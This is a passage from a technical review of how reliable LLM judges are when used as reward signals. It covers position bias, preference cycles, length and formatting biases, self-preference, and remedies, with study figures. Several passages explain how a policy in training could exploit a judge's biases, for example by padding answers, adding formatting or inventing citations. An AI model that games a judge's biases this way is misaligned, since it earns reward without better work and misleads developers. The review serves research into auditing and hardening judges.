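Turning off sampling can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a judge would give one answer an 8 with probability 0.55 and a 7 with probability 0.45, and another answer the reverse. At temperature zero, it scores them 8 and 7. The probability-weighted scores, which Lee and colleagues used as a reward, would be 7.55 and 7.45. Computing them takes only one call per answer but requires access to the judge's token probabilities. Weighting probably helps less if the judge reasons in writing first, since the reasoning often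 determines the score before the judge states it.

### Repeatable scores from strict and lenient judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested judges the way examination boards test human markers, and registered the hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 student essays three times on the 1,000-point scale of Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The scores were highly repeatable, with nine judges reaching the study's reliability threshold of 0.80 in a single call and the other three in two. The sampling temperature of 0.7 caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge.

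The same judges differed greatly in how harshly they scored overall. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below. On a second set of essays, in English, the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Agreement statistics showed almost none of these differences, because every judge's scores for the Brazilian essays correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56.

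Sunkavalli also broke down the variance of the Brazilian scores by source. The last column below applies this breakdown to GRPO training, with essays on one topic standing in for answers to one prompt.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Effect in a GRPO group scored by one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% | Differences the judges agree on |
| Topics | 3.5% | Cancels |
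| Severity of the judge | 16.7% | Cancels |
| Severity of the judge on a particular topic | 1.0% | Cancels |
| Judge's view of a particular essay | 14.3% | Remains, however often the call is repeated |
| Repeats of the same call | 7.8% | Averages out |

Severity is the largest error in the table, but it would do harm only if the training program sent some answers in a group to a strict judge and others to a lenient one. A judge's consistent error on a particular essay is harder to deal with. It accounts for almost twice as much variance as the noise between repeats, and calling the same judge again reproduces it. Part of it may come from features such as length or style, which a policy can learn to produce. The shares of variance might differ for answers from a single policy, which vary less than students' essays do.

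Sunkavalli sums up the result as "replication sharpens a biased estimate". On the English essays, the best judge came closer to human scores than two trained raters came to each other on only one of four essay sets. Correcting each judge's average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays from 191 points to 160, so most of the error was not a constant offset. (Severity also shifted by up to 133 points between versions of the same judge.)

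### Swapping the order

To test for position bias, researchers show the judge the same pair in both orders. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are 1.39 and −0.41. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, model position as an amount $\beta$ that raises the log-odds of whichever answer comes first:

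$$\ell_{\text{A first}}=\theta+\beta,\qquad \ell_{\text{A second}}=\theta-\beta$$

Half the sum of the two log-odds is the preference for A without the effect of position, $\theta=0.49$, which converts to a 62% preference for A. Half the difference is the position effect, $\beta=0.90$. (The paper's parameters are half as large.) Averaging the two original probabilities gives 60%.

In this example the judge picks whichever answer comes first, because $\beta$ is larger than $\theta$. If the judge had an 88% preference for A apart from position, the same $\beta$ would give A a 95% chance in one order and 75% in the other, so the verdict would be the same in both. The share of pairs whose verdict depends on order therefore reflects both the judge's bias and how close the answers in each pair are.

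Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries in both orders to three sizes of PaLM 2, a model from 2023. The largest chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the middle one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. People had a clear preference between the summaries in each pair, so the models would probably have repeated a position more often on closer pairs.

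In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) reversed the order of the two answers in each of 1,120 pairs, which covered a mix of benchmark questions and real user requests. Zhang and colleagues did the same with pairs of summaries, apparently 1,000 of them, at temperature zero.

| Judge | Study | Verdict depends on order | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
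| PaLM 2 Large | Lee and colleagues | 18% | First |
| PaLM 2 Small | Lee and colleagues | 21% | Second |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | Lee and colleagues | 56% | Second |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Feng and colleagues | 25% | Not given |
| Qwen3-4B | Feng and colleagues | 44% | Not given |
| Llama-3-8B | Feng and colleagues | 76% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Zhang and colleagues | about 14% | Second, slightly |
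| GPT-4o-mini | Zhang and colleagues | about 33% | Second |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Zhang and colleagues | about 91% | Second |

### Why the figures differ so much

Judges from the same period can differ widely in position bias. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdict depends on order unless its underlying preference for one answer exceeds about 99%. The threshold is about 76% for GPT-4o-mini and about 56% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A newer model may still have position bias, so a developer has to test the particular judge.

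Judges are also less consistent when the answers are close in quality. Feng and colleagues collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easier set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the harder one, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six, and judges were about 200% more inconsistent. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro changed their verdicts on nearly a quarter of the harder pairs. Training resembles the harder set, because a single policy writes all the answers in a group, so a low inconsistency rate measured on answers from different models may be too optimistic. Human raters were also inconsistent on up to 33% of the close pairs.

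Position bias also depends on the format of the judgement. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that it fell when the judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict and rose when the judge could declare a tie. Ties also complicate the count of changed verdicts. Feng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both count a tie in one order and a win in the other as a change, whereas Lee and colleagues' judges could not declare a tie.

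A judge can change its verdict when the answers are swapped without favouring either position. One that tossed a coin each time would contradict itself on half of all swapped pairs, but its choices would split evenly between first and second. The uneven split in the PaLM 2 results is therefore convincing evidence of position bias. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are less clear. Among its 142 order-dependent pairs, it chose the first answer both times in 38 and the second both times in 68, while the remaining 36 followed other patterns. It would be correct to report either that the model has almost no position bias, because the estimated $\beta$ is close to zero, or that order matters for about one pair in seven.

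The evidence is also mixed on which position judges favour. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for the same model. But GPT-4o-mini had also written one answer in every pair, always the one labelled A, so the 72% may partly reflect a preference for its own answers.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

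A judge's preferences form a cycle if it prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers usually report the share of response triples that form a cycle. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

Xu and colleagues had two judges compare three chatbots' answers to the same instruction in pairs, showing each pair in both orders at temperature zero. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of cases were cycles, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles in 20.9% to 22.9% of cases, which is not much better than tossing a coin. For more than 96% of instructions, at least one of this judge's three preferences changed when the two answers were swapped.

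Position bias does not explain all the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo produced some even when all three of its preferences stayed the same after the answers in each pair switched places. The judge may be applying different criteria to different pairs, for example accuracy when comparing A with B and clarity when comparing B with C. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference.

A low average rate of inconsistency can hide a few very inconsistent cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of summaries formed cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), but 33% to 50% of articles had at least one. On fluency, one judge produced at least one cycle for 67% of articles.

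Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles gives each article many chances to have one. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of 0.8% of triples would produce at least one cycle in about 36% of articles, close to the 33% found for the judge with that rate. A rate of 4.1% would produce cycles in about 90% of articles, but Mistral-Small-3.1, which had that rate, had them in only 50%. Its inconsistency was therefore concentrated in particular articles. The worst one had 17 cycles, and the maximum possible with eight summaries is 20.

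Haldar and Hockenmaier, using summaries from the same dataset, also found that repeatability was lowest for fluency. Nearly all of those summaries are fluent, so the judges had little to distinguish them by. Similarly, once a policy in training reliably meets a criterion, the remaining differences between its scores could be mostly error.

A preference model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent contradictory preferences. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with equal confidence, the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. The preference model then learns nothing from the three labels about which answer is better.

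The cycle test can also miss position bias. If the researcher always shows the answers in the same order, a judge that always picks the first answer in each pair produces no cycles, because its verdicts rank the answers in that order.

### Remedies and what they cost

Judging both orders and averaging the results doubles the number of calls. Xu and colleagues found that, for GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing the order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo it slightly increased them, because it left many of that judge's preferences close to 50%, where small differences decide which option is preferred. If a developer used Claude-Haiku-4.5 and kept only verdicts that agreed in both orders, about nine in ten of the summary pairs would have no label.

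Taking a majority vote over repeated calls reduces noise, but the number of calls needed grows quickly. In Yagubyan's study, one call matched the majority verdict of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Reaching about 90% took three calls, and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable questions, 15 calls were needed to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reliably reach 95%. During training, using those calls to judge more answers may be just as useful.

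Giving the judge fixed criteria addresses situational preference. When Feng and colleagues had judges write a rubric for the question before comparing answers, changed verdicts fell by 16.1%, and the number of preferences that would have to change to make a judge's ranking consistent fell by 11.0%. Panels of several judges improved consistency by up to 15%, while longer reasoning helped only slightly. Xu and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles, so a change that improves the result on one test can worsen it on another.

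Developers can also train the judge. Feng and colleagues tested six specially trained judges and found that training had made most of them more consistent. Training adds an upfront cost but no extra calls afterwards. Consistency alone would be a poor training target because a judge could achieve it by applying a bad rule every time, so the training data also needs correct verdicts.

### When order matters in training

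The effect of position bias depends on how the training program orders the answers. If the order is random, the bias only adds noise to the preference model's training labels. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small and one call per pair, position would decide 56% of the labels. About half of those would be right by chance, so even if all the others were correct, only 72% of the labels would be right. Averaging the results from both orders moves the label for a pair decided by position towards 50%, so that pair has little influence on the preference model.

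A fixed order is more dangerous. If a developer always puts the new model's answer before the old model's, a judge that favours the first position will favour the new model, and the preference model can learn to reward whatever distinguishes the new model's writing.

Some training programs instead compare each of the policy's answers with one fixed reference answer. If the policy's answer always comes first, every answer in the group gets the same advantage from its position. A moderate bias then mostly cancels, but a very strong one makes the judge prefer every answer to the reference, so the group provides no information. The policy cannot exploit the bias in either case, because nothing it writes changes where its answer appears. Position bias should therefore waste judgements more often than it changes the policy's behaviour. This prediction is theoretical, because the swap studies measured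 verdicts, not the effect of the bias on trained policies.

Pointwise scoring avoids order effects because the judge sees one answer at a time. It also rules out cycles, because numerical scores can always be ranked. Scores still vary between calls, and any preference the judge has for features of the answer itself remains. If the judge scores all the answers in a group within a single prompt, their order can matter again, so the program should shuffle them.

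### Consistent and wrong

A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass all three tests, including the one for cycles, because lengths can always be ranked.

Judges that are more consistent tend to be more accurate. Across 13 models, Feng and colleagues found that the ranking by consistency correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests agreement with known preferences, and at 0.80 with accuracy on LLMBar, which pairs correct answers with superficially attractive wrong ones. The first figure may be somewhat inflated, since some of the questions in the consistency test came from RewardBench 2. Both correlations could also arise because stronger models do better on all three tests, so they do not show that making a particular judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

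Agreement among different judges has the same limitation. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three qualified examiners and 26 language models grade 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Three leading models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, with an alpha of 0.77 against 0.36. The entire gap came from five answers to one question. The official grading rules did not specify how to mark a correct conclusion that omitted a decisive legal provision. On the disputed answers, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

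On those answers, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored in the minority's. Three examiners are too few to establish which reading is right. A policy trained on the models' scores would lose little reward by leaving out the provision, and its rewards would not reflect that one examiner considered the omission close to a failure.

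## Tests that change the length, style or wording of a response

Consistency tests miss some biases, such as a preference for longer answers. To find these, researchers rewrite an answer to change one feature while keeping the substance the same, then check whether the judge's verdict changes.

In the earlier formula for a judge's score, $b$ was the bonus for a feature. Adding that feature to an answer changes the score by

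$$\Delta s = b+\Delta q+\Delta\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta q$ is any change in quality that the edit causes by accident. The noise averages out over many edited answers, but $\Delta q$ may not. If padding an answer also makes it clearer, the test will overstate the judge's bias towards length.

In one of the two common versions of this test, the judge compares an answer with an edited copy of it, and a fair judge should declare a tie. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) takes the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature being tested and subtracts the share in which it prefers the version without it. For example, a judge that picks the longer copy in 60% of pairs and the shorter in 20% scores +0.40.

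The second version uses pairs of answers in which people have already chosen the better one. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the feature to the worse answer, removes it from the better one, and reports the share of the judge's correct verdicts that become wrong. If a judge was right about 80 pairs and the edits make it wrong about 20 of them, the rate is 25%. This version tests whether the judge's bonus for the feature can outweigh a real difference in quality. The first version detects much smaller bonuses, which group normalisation can enlarge in training.

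To test a pointwise judge, researchers edit a single answer and record the change in its score. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that most work on scoring bias follows this pattern.

### Edits that change the quality

Zhou and colleagues describe an edit that failed to make an answer worse. The prompt was "I want to argue with you", and the answer meant to be better offered a civil debate and asked for a topic. A language model, told to write a worse answer with attractive formatting, wrote a well-organised guide to arguing that was more useful. The researchers discarded the pair because a judge that preferred the guide would have been right.

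In one test of judges, a Gemini model made most of the edits, and a stronger Gemini model checked whether the answer that people had preferred was still better. The check removed 42% of the length edits and 39% of the formatting edits. Much of this loss probably had nothing to do with the edits, because the check also removed 35% of the pairs in which the only change was a statement of gender before the better answer. Gemini may have rated the other answer in those pairs higher even before the change. Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs and found that the originally better answer was still better in 97 of them.

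However, the checking model is itself a judge. If a longer answer misled it, the pair dropped out of the test, so the results may understate any bias that other judges share with it.

Another safeguard is to test judges with an edit whose effect on quality is known. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from about 485 words to 182, so the longer versions were more complete. All five judges preferred the longer versions, in 88% to 100% of pairs. A judge biased toward length would also pass this test. The test is more informative about a judge that shows no preference for padding, because it confirms that the judge still detects missing content. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, combines edits that should leave the verdict unchanged with edits that should move it in a known direction. It also repeats the unedited judgement to measure noise.

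These tests are easier to run on program code, because a researcher can confirm that an edited program still does the same thing. Moon, Hwang and colleagues found in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* that superficial changes, such as different variable names, comments or formatting, systematically affected judges' verdicts.

### Longer answers

The first tests of length bias simply padded responses. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, describe an earlier experiment that lengthened lists by repeating their items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 judged the padded version better more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time.

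Saito and colleagues wanted to know how GPT-4 treated ordinary answers. They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts, and GPT-4 compared pairs of them in both orders. When the difference in length was large, it almost always preferred the longer answer. But the longer answers may have been better, so the researchers turned to conversations that people had already compared. They measured length bias as

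$$P(\text{judge disagrees}\mid\text{people chose the shorter})-P(\text{judge disagrees}\mid\text{people chose the longer})$$

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, so both judges disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

In later tests, the direction of the bias depended on the judge. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers to nearly three times their length on average without adding facts. Sixteen of the rewritten answers came out shorter than the originals, so Soumik scored the pairs by actual length. Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer version, with scores of +0.44, +0.40 and +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude's score reflects a difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers short answers.

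Length preference also varies with the task. Saito and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 favoured short summaries when it scored them one at a time. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* reports that its judges picked shorter answers on average in 17 of 22 tasks and longer ones in the other five, but the comparison did not control for quality.

### Formatting and style

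Google warns in its guidance on auditing judges that they can give too much weight to grammar and formatting, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. To measure the effect of formatting, Soumik tested judges between April and June 2025 on 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders.

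| Judge | Preference for Markdown, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 for every judge, far below most of these figures, but measured it with pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as ties. On ordinary pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4o declared a tie 4% of the time. When Soumik swapped the answers and counted every changed verdict as a tie, the share of ties rose to 21%, so order affected the verdict on about one pair in six.

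Most of the judges favoured Markdown more strongly for mathematics than for creative writing. Some of this preference may be justified, since headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use.

Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University chose their features differently in *Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from November 2026. They looked at cases in which judges disagreed with people and searched for features that could explain the disagreement. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, there were 1,830 of these cases, and in each the human assessments unanimously differed from the model's. The researchers then edited answers in cases where the judge and people had agreed, and counted how often the judge reversed its verdict.

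| Feature added | Mean share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

Ordinary inconsistency could account for much of the last two rates, since some judges change their verdicts about that often when given the same pair again.

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after list edits and 36.6% after changes in length, although Soumik found it nearly neutral on formatting and length. The results may differ because opposite preferences can cancel in Soumik's scores. GPT-4o's +0.10 for formatting combines a preference for Markdown in mathematics with a preference for prose in creative writing. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list may also add content, unlike changing only its formatting.

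### Corrections that trade one bias for another

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge: an uncorrected baseline and eight corrections. The corrections included a five-part rubric, step-by-step reasoning, majority votes, and swapping the order of the answers. One method combined the rubric, reasoning and swapping, and declared a tie if the two orders gave different verdicts. The table shows how this method affected agreement with people, measured on 400 pairs of chatbot answers, and length bias, measured on the 50 expanded pairs.

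| Judge | Agreement with people, before → after | Length bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | −0.12 → +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | +0.24 → +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | +0.44 → +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | −0.04 → +0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | +0.40 → +0.32 |

Length bias moved towards longer answers for four of the five judges, including the three whose agreement with people improved most. The individual changes are uncertain with only 50 pairs, but a developer who chose a correction by its agreement with people could reward longer answers more. Soumik found no correction that reduced length bias for every judge. Reasoning alone reduced formatting bias, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

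The combined method also did badly on LLMBar, the test with superficially attractive wrong answers, where Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik attributes this kind of loss to the tie rule, which discards a correct verdict whenever the judge gives a different verdict after the swap.

*Auditing the Judge* proposes estimating each feature's effect by regression and subtracting it from the verdict, without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

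### Classifying biases and training judges to resist them

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice*, used automated edits to test 12 biases. Zhou and colleagues also list 12, but they exclude mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge by counting only verdicts that were correct before the edit. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, but it is biased if it prefers a wrong answer only after someone adds an invented citation.

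They sort the biases into four categories:

- **Superficial quality** covers length, citations, formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone and specific-sounding detail.
- **Context** covers cues outside the answers, such as a note that most people prefer the second one.
- **Presentation** covers the position of the answers.
- **Diversity** covers statements of gender or race in an answer.

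A policy can produce any of the features in the first and last categories. As with position, it normally can't control notes that someone else adds to the judge's prompt.

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 language-model judges and seven preference models. Among the language models, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 10.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, which was trained specifically for judging. Some features misled the judges much more often than others. Length misled o4-mini in 30.5% of cases, compared with 5.6% for citations, and formatting misled Claude-3.7-Sonnet in 22.1%, compared with 3.1% for citations.

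These rates include some noise. After the edits, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and only 118 wrong ones became correct.

Accuracy on unedited answers was a poor guide to bias. Two preference models were each right about 83% of the time, but the edits misled the first in 11.4% of cases and the second in 23.3%. The second model's average score gap between better and worse answers also shrank from 1.44 to 0.92. Counting changed verdicts misses some of this effect, which matters because training uses the scores as the reward.

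The researchers then trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer contained mistakes but also had a feature that judges tend to overrate. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these pairs lowered it to 20.7%, so ordinary judge training accounts for part of the gain. For a preference model built on the same Qwen model, adding these pairs lowered the rate from 30.4% to 12.2%. Both models scored about four points lower on JudgeBench, a test of judging correctness, than versions trained without these pairs.

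The trained Qwen judge was also more accurate on the edited pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). Claude did slightly worse on the edited pairs, so they were not easier in general. More likely, the Qwen judge learned to penalize the added features, which usually appeared in the worse answer in both the training data and the test. If so, the training replaced some of the bias with the opposite bias, and a policy trained with this judge might learn to avoid useful detail or formatting.

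### People like long answers too

A judge that replaces human raters should arguably share their preferences, so Saito and colleagues count a judge as biased only when it departs from them. In their data, people tended to prefer longer answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on human labels and the one trained on AI feedback both learned to write longer summaries.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared how often judges and people prefer the longer answer in *PRIMEAPE*, using 2,205 pairs of ordinary answers in seven languages. Twelve judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time on average, and people chose it 60.2% of the time. If 50% means no preference, human taste would account for about two-thirds of the judges' preference for length.

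The gap between judges and people depended on how much the answers differed in length. In verdicts on overall quality, judges chose the longer answer almost exactly as often as people did when the lengths were within 25% of each other, but 9.1 points more often when it was at least twice as long. The gap was also larger for naturalness (6.5 points) than for relevance (1.4). Length and content vary together in ordinary answers, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of length. Only one annotator chose between the answers in each pair, though a second person reviewed the choice.

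Saito and colleagues' measure can show a bias where this one shows none. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 42 of those 60 and on 22 of the other 40. The judge then also chooses the longer answer 60 times, as people do, so it has no excess preference for length. But it disagrees with people on 45% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 30% of the pairs where they chose the longer one, so Saito and colleagues' measure gives a bias of 0.15.

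For formatting, Soumik, the study's author, and a volunteer each compared 30 of the Markdown and prose pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. Llama's preference is further from the human one than its 73% suggests, because the judges could declare ties and the two people never did. When Llama did choose, it chose Markdown about 96% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the Gemini models chose Markdown so much more often that human taste is unlikely to explain all of their preference.

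The other edit tests provide less evidence about human taste. Soumik's human comparison did not include the length pairs, and Zhou and colleagues told their annotators to ignore the added feature when deciding which answer was better. Their check therefore confirms that the edits preserved the substance of the answers, but without that instruction, the same citations or formatting might have misled people too.

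### Whether the policy will write the feature

In edit studies, a researcher or a rewriting model adds the feature, so these studies do not measure how often a policy would produce it. If one answer in ten contains a bulleted list, 57% of groups of eight answers include at least one, so a bias towards lists can affect training immediately. If one answer in 10,000 cites an invented handbook, fewer than one group in 1,000 includes such an answer, and the policy might never learn to write them even if the judge always favours them. A rare feature can also spread once it has been rewarded, as some of the rare triggers did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

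A policy may also find a feature that no researcher thought to test. *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search for unknown biases rather than testing a fixed list. This can reveal more of the features a judge overrates, but predicting their effect on training also requires knowing what the policy tends to write.

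## Comparisons of how judges rate their own answers and those of other models

Researchers can also look for bias by having several models both write and judge answers, then comparing how each model rates its own answers with how it rates the others'. Unlike an edit study, this doesn't require them to choose a feature in advance. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models, such as those from the same company.

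### A table of judges and authors

Suppose models A, B and C answer the same questions, and each model then scores all the answers from 1 to 10. Their average scores might look like this:

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Judge A's scores don't show self-preference. It rates its own answers 1.5 points above the average it gives the other models' answers, but judges B and C also give A's answers 8.0. Judge B overrates its own answers by a full point compared with the 6.0 they get from A and C, even though it scores them half a point below the average it gives the other models' answers. General leniency can't explain this, since B scores A's and C's answers exactly as the other judges do.

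Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Surface* that Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. A panel of three outside models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers.

Much of the interest in self-preference goes back to Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who asked whether judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 study found that models both recognised and favoured their own outputs, that stronger recognition went with stronger preference, and that fine-tuning could increase both. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later papers that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

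A judge can also favour its own answers without recognising them. A commenter on *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2024 paper, suggests that judging an answer partly means answering the question again and comparing the results. A model tends to reach the same answer each time, so it is more likely to mark its own answer correct.

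### Ways to control for quality

Chen and colleagues treated the majority verdict of their three outside judges as correct. The outside judges agreed with people on 74% of 100 test pairs. Self-preference was measured as the share of comparisons in which a judge picked its own answer minus the share in which the outside judges picked that answer. Small judges were far more biased than large ones by this measure. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

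A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can also appear to prefer its own. If it chose at random, it would pick its own answers half the time, and if those answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, its apparent self-preference would be 42 percentage points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by looking only at comparisons where the judge's own answer was worse. They replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival, and checked whether the judge voted for the replacement just as often.

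The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of its vote on average, and gave other models' inferior answers almost the same share. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies using this comparison as a control, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference on average. The rest was concentrated in larger judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 19.3 points more than other models' wrong answers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave its own 23.3 points more.

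Larger judges can look nearly unbiased on Chen and colleagues' measure because two kinds of error offset each other. If a judge's answers deserve to win a share $a$ of comparisons, the measure equals

$$(1-a)\,u-a\,m$$

where $u$ is the share of deserved losses that the judge awards to itself, and $m$ is the share of deserved wins that it awards to the rival. With $a=0.5$ and both error rates at 30%, the result is zero. Roytburg and colleagues examine only $u$, which is where a judge gives itself credit it hasn't earned.

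*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored answers from 20 other models, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with the matched answers from other models, in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear preference.

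Seven of the 20 judges picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of pairs with a large difference in quality, and four of those seven did little better than chance. The judges are still split when all seven are left out, with six favouring their own answers and five favouring those of other models.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences for style, although they intended it to. It measures how often the judge, comparing two other models' answers, picks a designated one in both orders. Since each answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. If a judge likes lists and also writes many of them, its liking for lists is therefore counted as self-preference. A judge whose own answers lack a feature it likes would appear biased against itself, which may explain some of the negative results.

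### A fixed answer and a changing judge

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. Self-preference is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven models minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did on average.

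Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

Other measures from the same judgements gave different impressions of self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It was probably strict with every answer but less strict with its own. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rivals, but the outside judges also usually ranked them first, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show who was right when a judge disagreed with the outside judges.

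Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues (2025), in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the descriptions. The regression was

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

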